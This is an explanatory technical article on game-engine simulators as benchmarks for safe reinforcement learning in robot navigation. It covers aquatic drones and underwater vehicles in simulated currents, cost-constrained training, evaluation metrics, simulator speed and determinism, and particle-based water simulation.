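# Game-engine simulators as benchmarks for safe robot reinforcement learning, and how well the trained policies transfer to harder conditions

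## Learning to navigate by trial and error, and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards based on the results. Robotics researchers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and find their way. They do most of this training in simulators because robots make many mistakes while learning. Some of these simulators run on game engines, the software that computes physics, collisions and images for video games. A simulator with a fixed task and scoring method can serve as a benchmark, on which different groups train their robots and compare results.

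Two such benchmarks, from the University of Verona and collaborators, simulate robots in water. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021) simulates a surface drone that must cross moving water with obstacles in it. *Aquatic Navigation* (Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara, 2024) adds an underwater vehicle that must find its way through caves. Both require the robot to reach its destination safely. How well a good score predicts performance in rougher water, or on a real boat, depends first on what the score measures.

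The 2021 drone illustrates the basic terms. Its task is mapless navigation, so it has to reach a target without a map, using only local sensor readings and the target's direction and distance. The *state* is everything about the drone and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as the drone's position, heading and speed, the position of each obstacle and the shape of the waves. The drone never receives the full state. Ten times a second it gets an *observation*, made up of 15 laser distance readings across the front half-circle plus the target's bearing and distance. The *policy*, a small neural network, turns the observation into an *action*, which in one version of the task is a choice among seven settings of the two motors. The simulator then returns a *reward*, which is +1 on arrival, −1 on a crash, and otherwise the distance by which the drone has come closer to the target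 since the last step. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to an arrival, a crash or (in most benchmarks) a time limit.

The learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Without discounting, the drone's progress rewards add up to the total reduction in its distance to the goal, whatever route it takes. A drone that narrowly misses a rock therefore earns as much as one that stays well clear of it. With discounting, it earns slightly more because it arrives sooner. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, observed this effect in a simulated robot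 arm reaching past two pillars. When the reward penalised contact but not closeness, the arm learned to pass the pillars about 1 cm away.

### Why the training happens in simulation

Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2025), in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, trained a simulated ferry to steer through port channels in a simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Training took 5,000 episodes and about 42 hours. The share of episodes in which the ferry reached its final goal without a collision rose from near zero to roughly 60% and stayed there, and most of the remaining failures were collisions. The ferry therefore failed at least about 2,000 times during training. Lesy and colleagues say that learning on a real vessel takes too long, costs too much and is dangerous. Corsi and colleagues add that it is difficult to rescue a vehicle after an accident.

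Other benchmarks need far more practice. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, gave each policy 500 million time steps. That would take about 165 days at the game's normal speed, but the simulator ran it in about two hours. The paper's maps of where the learner went show that it often hit walls early in training, when it was still exploring at random.

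Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, say that training typically happens mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal. They expect more training on real robots in future, because some of the world's complications are hard to simulate. For now, a crash during training harms nobody, and safety mainly concerns how the finished policy behaves.

### A current the boat cannot sense

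The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It assumes the *Markov property*, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a grid square from which the learner moves to one of three neighbours with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, regardless of how it reached that square.

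Suppose a boat is moving forward at 1 m per second toward a target 20 m ahead, with a rock 7 m ahead and 2 m to the right of its course. In still water it passes the rock. If a current pushes it to the right at 0.3 m per second and it keeps steering straight ahead, it drifts 2.1 m in seven seconds and hits the rock. Without a sensor for the current, the boat's first observation and first action are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ. The observation therefore lacks the Markov property, although a full state that included the current would have it. This is called *partial observability*, and the current is a hidden state.

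Corsi and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in their simulator. They steered an underwater vehicle along a collision-free path with no water forces acting on it. When a second vehicle repeated those actions with currents switched on, it hit the cave walls three times.

Suppose next that the current turns halfway through the trip and pushes left. A boat that has learned to steer slightly left will now go off course. From on board, the rule linking actions to outcomes appears to have changed. A process whose rules change over time is called *non-stationary*, but whether this one qualifies depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the current and the law by which it turns, the rules are fixed. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a process can look non-stationary to a learner with partial information even when the underlying process is stationary. *An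 Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) studies the case where a hidden condition stays constant for a time and then switches without notice.

Both aquatic benchmark papers describe their water as non-stationary. But simulated water follows fixed equations, so much of its unpredictability within an episode arguably comes from what the boat cannot sense. This matters in practice because a policy can sometimes infer a hidden state from what has just happened. For example, if a boat steers straight ahead but drifts to the right of its course, the drift gives the policy an estimate of the current.

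Wang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *DOB-Net*, built on this idea for small underwater vehicles in currents and waves that can overpower their thrusters. They argue that these disturbances are too large and too regular to treat as random noise, and that they break the Markov assumption. One remedy is to give the policy a history of its most recent states and actions, but it is hard to infer the current from a short history and hard to train with a long one. Wang and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which learns what information to keep from step to step. Marchesini and colleagues put a recurrent layer in their drone's network for a similar reason.

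Memory can help a robot navigate around moving obstacles, but it may help little or even hurt when the obstacles are fixed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, tested wheeled robots on simulated obstacle courses. When two walls moved and the robot had to judge whether to pass or wait, a recurrent policy succeeded in 82% of episodes, against 67% for a memoryless one. On courses with fixed obstacles, the best policy with memory succeeded in 68%, against 65% without memory, and doubling its history from four steps to eight lowered its success rate to 46%.

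### Cost, and a limit on it

When a single reward covers both reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, the robot's behavior depends on how the two are weighted. The standard reward for the 2024 caves gives 500 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.01 for a collision, so 50,000 collision penalties would cancel one arrival. Corsi and colleagues then added a penalty for being close to the walls, which reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. Raising the collision penalty alone is unreliable. In Hao's robot-arm experiments, the arm still passed about 1 cm from the pillars when the penalty was multiplied by 25. Multiplying it by 50 gave an average distance of 1.7 cm, but results varied widely between training runs.

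The alternative is to keep separate accounts. *Cost* is a second signal that the simulator returns beside the reward, for instance 1 for every time step in contact with a rock and 0 otherwise. A *constrained Markov decision process* asks for the highest expected return among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget b:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

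Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over the episodes the policy would produce. Ji and colleagues allow several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. Tomilin and colleagues use the partially observable version, in which the policy receives only camera images.

The constraint limits only the average cost across episodes, so it allows violations in individual episodes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the budget is 0.1, and there is no discount, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore describes the guarantees as only statistical. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ at 0.99, a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the sum, so late crashes count for less than early ones.

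Some formulations are stricter. *Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), on underwater vehicles, bounds the probability of a collision. In the example just given, this is equivalent to bounding the expected cost, but the two bounds differ if the cost also depends on how long a collision lasts or how hard the robot hits. Xu and colleagues define the navigation problem as maximising the chance of reaching the goal within a time limit and without any collisions.

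### Success rate, collision rate and average cost

Three measures are common in published results. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its target. The collision rate is the share in which it hits something at least once. The average cost is the total cost divided by the number of episodes. The results below are invented examples for two policies in a simulator where contact does not end the episode and each time step in contact adds 1 to the total cost.

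| Episode | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reached, cost 1 | reached, cost 0 |
| 2 | reached, cost 0 | reached, cost 0 |
| 3 | reached, cost 1 | out of time, cost 0 |
| 4 | reached, cost 0 | reached, cost 0 |
| 5 | reached, cost 1 | out of time, cost 10 |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Collision rate | 60% | 20% |
| Average cost | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Reached without contact | 40% | 60% |

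The bold policy has a higher success rate, but the cautious one has a lower collision rate. The bold policy also has a lower average cost, because its three collisions were brief, while the cautious boat spent ten steps pinned against a rock. A cost budget of 1 per episode would accept the bold policy and reject the cautious one, even though the bold one collides three times as often. If only collision-free arrivals count as successes, the cautious policy has the higher success rate.

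In actual experiments too, the ranking of policies can reverse depending on whether they are judged by success or by collisions. When Hao's simulated arm was trained with a reward term for keeping its distance from obstacles, it reached its goal in 93.5% of test episodes at the end of training and never collided. Without that term, it reached the goal in 99.0% of episodes and collided in 4.0%. The arm can pass through a pillar and carry on, so its success rate, which ignores collisions, stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes.

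A low collision rate can also mislead, because a robot can avoid collisions by barely moving. *DUGM-R* (2026) compared several navigation methods, and the planner with the fewest collisions reached the goal in only 35.6% of episodes and ran out of time in 61.1%.

Benchmarks also define safety differently. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, records a collision when two hulls overlap, whereas an earlier ship simulator recorded a near miss when ships came within 555 m of each other. Under the hull definition, learned policies could reach most destinations and still collide in 20 to 45% of episodes. In the 2021 aquatic benchmark, a crash ends the episode, and Corsi and colleagues treated a single collision as complete failure in their final cave test. Success in those two cases requires arriving without a collision, so their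 success rates are not comparable with those from a simulator that lets the robot continue after a collision.

### Three senses of "harder conditions"

Claims that a policy copes with harder conditions can refer to quite different tests. The mildest test changes the layout but keeps the physics the same. Lesy and colleagues tested their finished ferry policy on 25 new port layouts, and it succeeded in 57.2% of episodes, close to its rate in training. A layout change can still be severe, and scores under training conditions may not show which policies will cope with it. Hao trained policies with and without the distance term using pillars 3 cm in radius. At that size their rates of clean arrival were statistically indistinguishable, at 94.3% and 92.5%. With 5.5 cm pillars, the rate was 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

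A second kind of test keeps the map the same but strengthens the disturbances, such as by using faster currents, higher waves or noisier sensors. When Lesy and colleagues ran their simulated ferry with no current, a low current and a moderate current, faster water pushed it further off a straight path. This kind of test checks whether a policy trained in the weaker current still reaches its target safely in the stronger one.

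The third is a physical robot, where sensors, motors, delays and surroundings all differ from the simulator at once. Some researchers prepare for this with domain randomisation, training across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a controller trained in simulation on a different model of vehicle still stabilised a real underwater vehicle.

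Results in simulation can be a poor guide to performance on physical courses. Xu and colleagues found that policies with and without memory performed nearly equally well on fixed simulated courses. On physical courses, the policy with memory succeeded in seven of nine trials and the policy without memory in two, which is a large difference, though from a small sample.

All three tests apply only after learning has stopped. Many researchers instead train on a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty. Corsi and colleagues started their vehicle in a roomy cave without currents, moved it to a narrower one with currents at half strength, and finished at full strength. At each stage they kept the network's weights and trained it further. Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels of one task. On the hardest level, it earned nearly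 three times the reward of a policy trained only on that level for all 300 million steps.

These results concern how to train well. The policy has already practised on the hard task before it receives its final score, so the score does not measure how it would have performed there without that practice. Corsi and colleagues describe weights as "transferred" from one cave to the next, where they serve as a starting point for more learning. In the sense that matters for safety, transfer means freezing the policy and then changing the conditions.

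## What a game engine offers a benchmark, and what it leaves out

Simulators make it easy to test a trained policy in new surroundings without retraining it. Game engines suit this well because designers can build almost any scene in them. But engine makers write their software for players, who can do without some things a safety benchmark needs, such as accurate forces and identical results from the same starting conditions.

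### One cycle of training

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) describes a game as a loop in which the engine reads the player's input, updates the physics and draws a picture. In training, a learning program provides the input instead of a player.

Suppose a policy controls a simulated boat and chooses an action, such as full power on the left motor, ten times per simulated second. The program sends each action to the engine, which converts it into a force on the hull and advances the physics by a fixed time step. In Unity, a widely used engine, the default step is 0.02 seconds, so it runs five steps per action. At each step, the engine updates the boat's speed and position and checks whether the hull overlaps a rock. If they overlap, the engine pushes them apart and changes the boat's velocity.

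After the fifth step, the simulator computes the reward and, in a safety benchmark, the cost. It checks whether the boat has arrived, crashed or run out of time, and if so moves it to a new starting point. Then it computes the sensor readings, for instance by measuring the distance from the hull to the nearest obstacle along each of several straight lines. If the policy uses a camera, the engine also renders an image. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for training robots, follows much the same order. It reports crashes and time limits separately, which helps training because a crash rules out any later reward, while a boat that runs out of time might still have arrived.

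The fixed step matters for reproducibility. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explains that Unity normally adjusts the time between frames so that a game keeps pace with the real world. When a scene becomes too complex, each frame covers more time and the simulation gets coarser, so a policy trained on a slow computer would learn in a slightly different world from one trained on a fast computer. Ward and colleagues at DeepMind therefore set the time between frames themselves. They also let one action span many frames. In one task, the learner places a block, and the engine returns the next observation only after a ball has rolled over the blocks and come to rest. A "step" in published results can thus cover very different amounts of simulated time.

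A fixed step also lets the simulation run faster than real time, since the engine can start on the next 0.02 seconds of motion as soon as it has computed the last, even if only a millisecond has passed. Rendering usually takes more computing than physics, so a policy that relies on distance sensors trains faster with rendering switched off. Researchers can also run many copies of a scene in parallel and pool the experience.

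### How Unity connects to a learning program

Corsi and colleagues built the 2024 aquatic benchmark in Unity, and they count the ML-Agents toolkit as one of the engine's crucial advantages. Juliani, Berges and colleagues describe ML-Agents in *Unity* (2018). Their employer, Unity Technologies, publishes the toolkit. A designer builds a scene in Unity's editor and marks the boat as an *Agent*, the object that collects observations, takes actions and receives rewards. *Sensors* supply the agent with camera images, distance readings or lists of numbers. A single object called the *Academy* counts the steps and coordinates all the agents in the scene. Agents with the same behaviour name share one policy and pool their training data, so a scene with twelve boats can collect data from all of them at once.

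The learning program runs separately, in Python, and exchanges messages with Unity. A wrapper translates these messages into the commands of Gym, a standard interface that lets a learning program use the same commands with different simulators. One command starts an episode, and another sends an action and collects the result. Corsi and colleagues value this compatibility because the most popular implementations of learning algorithms are written for Gym. The Academy also holds parameters that the program can change during training, such as gravity or the number of obstacles, so researchers can raise the difficulty in stages or reserve some settings for testing.

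Juliani and colleagues say that ML-Agents can run simulations at up to 100 times real speed, depending on the computer and the scene. They timed 1,000 steps of several tasks. The simplest, in which the agent moves left or right along a line, took 0.8 milliseconds per step. A task with one small camera image took 2.0 milliseconds. A scene with twelve agents, each balancing a ball, took 5.1 milliseconds, or 0.4 per agent.

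### The case for engines, and their faster rivals

Corsi and colleagues argue that older tools force a choice between realism and speed. Gazebo, a simulator long used in robotics, lacks the fast, parallel computation that learning requires. MuJoCo and Bullet, the physics engines behind many learning benchmarks, often give up accuracy for speed. They argue that game engines can provide both, and that Unity in particular can run without rendering, speed up simulated time and wait for the learner between steps.

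Other researchers describe MuJoCo in nearly opposite terms. Ward and colleagues call it a high-quality physics engine that simulates jointed bodies accurately but is weaker at rendering realistic images. Juliani and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in Unity, also credit MuJoCo with high-quality physics, but criticize its graphics and the difficulty of adding and removing objects during a run. Tomilin and colleagues, who built the HASARD benchmark on the Doom engine, consider MuJoCo slow and computationally demanding. These descriptions give little reason to think Unity simulates solid bodies more accurately than MuJoCo.

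Speed is a weaker argument for game engines because other simulators can run both physics and training on a graphics processor (GPU). Conventional setups compute physics on the main processor and train the network on the GPU, so data has to move between them at every step. Isaac Lab keeps both jobs on the GPU, which simulates thousands of copies of a scene at once. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does the same for safety benchmarks. Its eight tasks run on a GPU version of MuJoCo, and several are based on Safety-Gymnasium, which computes most of its physics on the main processor. In tests on one machine, using three tasks that exist in both benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second, and CRAX at between 340,000 and about a million.

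Fast simulation does not always require a GPU. *IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates two-dimensional navigation on a single processor core. With 1,000 robots in one arena, each with a 64-beam laser scanner, one step took 178 milliseconds. At the slow end, *UnrealZoo* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the Unreal engine could supply 640-by-480-pixel images of realistic scenes.

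The table converts these measurements into the time needed for 500 million steps, the amount of practice each policy had in HASARD.

| Simulator and task | Steps per second | Hardware | Time for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal (UnrealZoo), one colour image per step | 83 | one RTX 4090 GPU | 70 days |
| Unity ML-Agents, one small image per step | 490 | not given with the figure | 12 days |
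| Unity ML-Agents, simplest task | 1,250 | not given with the figure | 4.6 days |
| IR-SIM, 1,000 robots with laser scanners | 5,600 | one processor core | 25 hours |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 3,000 to 20,000 | 72-core processor | 7 to 46 hours |
| Doom (HASARD), small images | up to 50,000 | "standard hardware" | 2.8 hours |
| CRAX, humanoid | 340,000 | one H100 GPU | 25 minutes |
| Isaac Lab, robot hand grasping an object | over 900,000 | eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs | 9 minutes |
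| CRAX, simpler robots | about 1,000,000 | one H100 GPU | 8 minutes |

A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need about 1.6 years without a break to make 500 million decisions. The slowest simulator in the table is eight times faster.

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Unity and Unreal figures are for a single running copy, and running several copies on one computer would narrow the gap. Isaac Lab's figure includes the time spent on learning, while the others mostly measure simulation alone. The published numbers are also not always consistent. HASARD's two-hour training runs imply nearly 70,000 steps per second, more than the 50,000 the paper gives as the top speed. Still, these details are too small to account for differences of several hundredfold. If speed were the only concern, there would be little reason today to use a game engine for a benchmark with solid obstacles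 and no images.

The longer a benchmark's policies train, the faster its simulator needs to be. Unity is fast enough for training runs of about 2.5 million steps, the point at which Corsi and colleagues introduced the last of their training caves. At 0.8 milliseconds each, those steps take about half an hour, plus the time needed to simulate the water.

Extra speed is most valuable for repeating experiments, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce very different policies. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest level of every task. The 95% confidence interval narrowed from about ±90% of the average score with two runs to ±22% with five. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, so the results looked more certain than they did after 20 runs. The full comparison of methods took two weeks on one GPU,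 and the team estimates it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. It covered 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and no method was best across all of them. The method that stayed within the safety limit most often, in 96% of the combinations, earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two.

GPU simulators have limits of their own. Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX when only a few copies of the environment were running, so CRAX's speed advantage depends on running thousands. The GPU version of MuJoCo still lacks some types of collision. CRAX can render images on the GPU, but on five of its eight tasks no method learned a meaningful policy from them, even when it could ignore the safety cost. Isaac Lab's most realistic camera ran out of memory with more than 48 copies, and scaling to thousands required a less demanding camera with slightly worse images.

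### Finished scenes and moving characters

Game engines also come with a large supply of ready-made worlds. Zhong and colleagues spent two years gathering 100 scenes from Unreal's online marketplace, where artists publish their work. The scenes include houses, supermarkets, train stations, factories, temples and mountains, and the largest covers 16 square kilometres. Some have snowfall, sandstorms or thunderstorms. Researchers can choose how many people, animals, cars, motorcycles, drones and four-legged robots to add.

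These characters find their own way around using the engine's map of the surfaces they can walk or drive on. On city maps, pedestrians favour the pavement and vehicles favour the road. Hazards in Safety-Gymnasium, by contrast, either stay still or follow fixed paths, according to the HASARD paper. A robot crossing a crowd of these characters has to solve a harder prediction problem, closer to what it would meet in a street.

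UnrealZoo can also vary how often the policy acts. In the usual training cycle, the simulation pauses while the network chooses an action, but a physical robot's surroundings keep changing. A benchmark that always pauses would therefore miss the effect of acting less often. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in a policy that follows a moving target with its camera. When the policy acted 30 times per simulated second, it kept up for the whole episode in 92% of trials. The success rate fell to 62% at ten actions per second and 34% at three.

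Realistic images matter only if the policy uses them. The aquatic vehicles navigate by distance sensors, so Unity's graphics mainly help human observers. Even in UnrealZoo, the navigation policies that Zhong and colleagues trained received an object mask instead of the colour image. In this mask, the engine has already labelled the object each pixel belongs to. With these masks, the policies reached the target in 32% of episodes on a rooftop and 52% in an industrial area, while human players always succeeded. A physical camera supplies no such labels, so these scores do not show how well the policies would cope with real images.

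Game engines are also no longer the only source of realism. *Isaac Lab* describes photorealistic rendering, scanned buildings and scenes reconstructed from the real world. It also criticises AirSim, an Unreal-based simulator, for packaging each simulation as a finished game, so that many changes require going back to the engine. UnrealZoo has a similar restriction, because marketplace licences do not allow its makers to share the original scene files and they distribute compiled programs instead. Users can change the weather, the characters or the camera by command, but they cannot freely rebuild the scene.

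### Physics made for players

Chance and colleagues observe that players want a responsive game and will accept an inaccurate one. Some engine-based benchmarks openly make the same trade-off. The HASARD paper says its simulator lacks accurate physics. In UnrealZoo, a character opens a door by playing an animation, and the door switches from closed to open without the character turning the handle. This is adequate for studying how a robot plans a route through a building, but not for testing whether it could open the door.

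A game engine and a robotics simulator can run on the same physics software. Unity can use NVIDIA's PhysX, as Isaac Lab does, and MuJoCo is available as a Unity plug-in. Much of the difference is in the features built around that software. NVIDIA has added friction and motor models for robots, and Isaac Lab can delay a command on its way to a motor, reduce the available force at high speed, or imitate a particular motor with a network trained on measurements from it. In a general-purpose engine, the benchmark's designer has to add such details. For example, a simulated boat whose propellers respond instantly will stop and turn more promptly than a physical one, so it can pass closer to rocks without hitting them.

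Contacts are approximate in both kinds of simulator. The software moves objects in steps, so with a step of 0.05 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second jumps half a metre at a time. Engines can divide a step into smaller ones, but this takes more computing. When two solid objects overlap, the software has to separate them, and different rules for doing so produce different bounces. Simulators therefore measure whether a boat has touched a rock more reliably than how hard it hit or how long it stayed in contact. This matters for benchmarks that add to the cost at every time step of contact.

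### Different runs from the same start

Even a fixed time step does not guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. A simulation is *deterministic* if the same starting state and the same actions always produce the same result. A deterministic simulator can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same error every time.

Chance and colleagues tested determinism in CARLA, a driving simulator based on Unreal. They set up six scenes at a road junction, with cars and pedestrians following prescribed routes. In three of the scenes the road users collided, and in the other three they did not. The team ran each scene 1,000 times with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds, and recorded everyone's position every tenth of a second. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to keep the processors busy, at levels from zero to 95% of capacity. Their measure was the largest standard deviation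 in position, for any road user *a* at any time *t*:

$$\max_{a,t}\ \sigma_a(t)$$

They chose 1 cm as the acceptable limit, because a test has to distinguish a collision from a near miss.

| Scene | Largest deviation | Largest deviation before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
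| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Collisions caused the most variation between runs. In the scene where a car hit a pedestrian, the path of a second, uninvolved car also began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues advise ending a test at the first collision and keeping the computer below 75% load.

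A likely cause is a change in the order of the computer's calculations. Computers round results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The rounding is repeatable if the order stays the same, but a busy machine that divides the work among many processor cores may change the order. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but did not remove it. In an earlier trial, Unreal's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. The figures apply to one computer and an old version of Unreal, but GPU simulators also divide their work among many cores, so they may need the same check.

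Rare deviations are easy to overlook. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. If that is the true rate, someone who repeats a test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

The cars in this study followed fixed routes. A trained policy reacts to what it senses, so it might correct a small deviation or, when choosing which side of a rock to pass, take a different route because of it. This random variation may do little harm during training, which already involves much randomness. It matters more when researchers compare two policies with similar collision rates or replay a rare crash to find its cause. Running many copies at once can increase the variation, because it adds the kind of machine load that increased deviations in CARLA. The 2021 aquatic benchmark ends an episode at the first crash, so later events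 cannot affect the score. A benchmark that lets the robot continue and keeps adding up the cost also scores what happens after the crash, which was the least repeatable part of the run in CARLA.

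## Simulated water as a source of unpredictable conditions

Water is harder for a game engine to simulate than a solid object such as a rock, because it changes shape, flows around things and pushes on a robot's whole hull at once. The two aquatic benchmarks simulate water differently, so their robots face different kinds of disturbance.

| | 2021 benchmark | 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | surface drone | underwater vehicle in caves, plus a separate surface task |
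| Water | waves on a sheet of triangles | fluid made up of particles |
| Distance readings across the front half-circle | 15 | 28 |
| Other inputs | target's bearing and distance | target's direction, vehicle's linear and angular velocity |
| Total inputs | 17 | 31 |
| Actions | seven motor settings, or a continuous speed for each motor | go forward, turn, change depth |

### A drone on a moving sheet

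Marchesini and colleagues modelled their drone on a physical boat from INTCATCH, an EU-funded project. Such boats can monitor water quality in place of people who collect samples by hand. The drone works in shallow water, has a top speed of 3 m per second and steers by running its two propellers at different power levels. Of its seven possible actions, three turn left, three turn right and one drives straight ahead. It makes ten decisions a second, so at top speed it covers 30 cm between decisions. The team considers this rate enough on water, though the trained networks could make about 60 decisions a second.

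The drone detects the obstacles around it only coarsely. If its 15 laser beams are evenly spaced, they are about 13 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 1.1 m between beams at a distance of 5 m, so they could miss a narrow post. With 28 beams, the gap at the same distance is about 0.6 m.

To make waves, the simulator divides a flat plane into triangles and moves their corners. A designer could set the height of each corner with a formula such as

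$$h(x,t) = A \sin\left(2\pi\left(\frac{x}{\lambda} - \frac{t}{T}\right)\right)$$

where A is the height of a crest above still water, λ is the distance between crests and T is the time between them. This formula is only an illustration, since Marchesini and colleagues give none of their own. Unity's physics then computes how the boat and the surface interact, including gravity, friction and viscosity.

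This method can lift, tilt and push a boat, and it takes little computation even over a large area. But the formula doesn't account for the boat or any rocks, so waves pass straight through a rock without bouncing off it or leaving calm water behind it, and the boat makes no wake. If the corners move only up and down, each point has a single height, so a wave cannot curl over and break. There is also no water beneath the sheet, so the designer has to add any current as a separate force.

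Marchesini and colleagues considered simulating the water as particles but judged such methods unsuitable for their water surface, perhaps because they require so many particles. A triangle mesh covering a 100 m square of water needs about 10,000 corners if they are 1 m apart. Filling the same square to a depth of only 1 m with particles 10 cm apart takes 10 million particles.

### Caves filled with particles

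Corsi and colleagues did use particles for caves, which are smaller than lakes. They simulated the water with Zibra Liquids, a Unity plug-in that lets a designer set properties such as viscosity and surface tension. ZibraAI, the company that markets it to game developers, says it can simulate several million particles in real time on high-end hardware and hundreds of thousands on a laptop. Corsi and colleagues cite early tests in which a modest graphics card, the GTX 1050, simulated 300,000 particles in 7 milliseconds. If every training step needed one such update, simulating the water alone would take nearly five hours over 2.5 million steps, compared with about half an hour for the simplest Unity task.

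The plug-in uses a form of the *material point method*. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unstructured Moving Least Squares Material Point Methods*, describe the method as a hybrid technique for solids that deform strongly, usually with a regular background grid. Graphics programmers also use it for liquids. The particles carry the water's mass and velocity, and the grid is where the program computes forces. At each step, every grid point i first takes on the average velocity of the nearby particles p:

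$$v_i = \frac{\sum_p w_{ip}\, m_p v_p}{\sum_p w_{ip}\, m_p}$$

Here m is a particle's mass, v its velocity and w a weight that decreases as the particle gets farther from the grid point. The program then changes the grid velocities to account for gravity, pressure and viscosity, and corrects them where the water meets a wall or a hull. Finally, it updates the particles' velocities from the grid, moves the particles and resets the grid.

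ZibraAI's version follows the moving least squares form. *A Moving Least Squares Material Point Method with Displacement Discontinuity* (Hu, 2018) introduced this form along with two-way coupling between the material and rigid bodies. With this coupling, water pushes a hull and the hull pushes back. To find where the water meets an object, ZibraAI uses a small neural network that reproduces the object's *signed distance field*, a function that gives the distance from any point to the object's surface.

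A particle fluid can part around a rock, speed up in a narrow passage and swirl behind an outcrop, so its push on the vehicle can vary from place to place. Corsi and colleagues used this effect in their third training cave, a long series of curves, where they significantly increased the water particles' velocity.

The main limit is resolution. If 300,000 particles fill a stretch of cave holding 250 cubic metres of water, each one represents 0.8 litres, a cube about 9 cm across, and the simulation cannot reproduce eddies smaller than that. Averaging the particles' velocities onto a grid can also erase motion. If two equal particles pass on either side of a grid point in opposite directions at 1 m per second, the velocity at that point is zero and their swirl is lost. More elaborate versions of the method keep some of this information.

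Nilles and Müller, in *A Moving Least Squares Material Point Method for varied porous material interactions*, list unwanted energy loss, noise and instability among the faults of some versions of the method, and address them with the moving least squares form. Fluid can also stick to solids, which they correct with a second grid coupled to the first only on contact. This sticking would matter most close to a cave wall, where collisions happen. Corsi and colleagues do not discuss whether ZibraAI's software corrects for it.

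Changes to the plug-in also make the benchmark harder to reproduce. Zibra now lists Zibra Liquids as a legacy product and has replaced it with another, whose water may behave differently. Zibra also warns that separate fluid simulations in one scene do not interact, so if a designer fills a long cave with several blocks of water, no water flows between them.

The underwater vehicle's inputs leave part of this motion hidden. Besides 28 distance readings, they include only three numbers, which cover the target's direction and the vehicle's linear and angular velocity. The linear velocity is therefore probably a single speed, which would not directly reveal sideways drift. The distance readings may also be unrealistically accurate. Corsi and colleagues describe the sensor as lidar, which measures distance with light, but many underwater vehicles rely on sonar. *Unified Planning-Learning Framework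 for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* lists bubbles and stray echoes among the things that can corrupt a sonar map.

For every episode, the surface task in the same benchmark generates a new map of rocks and reefs and new positions for the boat and its target. Corsi and colleagues consider this task easier because the boat does not have to control its depth. They ran most of their experiments in the caves.

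### Replaying a path with the currents on

The second vehicle in Corsi and colleagues' replay test repeated the commands from a run without water forces, no matter how far it drifted, and hit the cave walls three times.

A policy that reacts to its sensors is in a different position. Suppose a vehicle should stay in the middle of a tunnel while a current pushes it sideways at u = 0.1 m per second. Under fixed commands it is 3 m off course after 30 seconds. Now suppose a controller measures the offset y from the distances to the walls and moves the vehicle back at a speed of ky. The offset then follows

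$$\frac{dy}{dt} = u - k y$$

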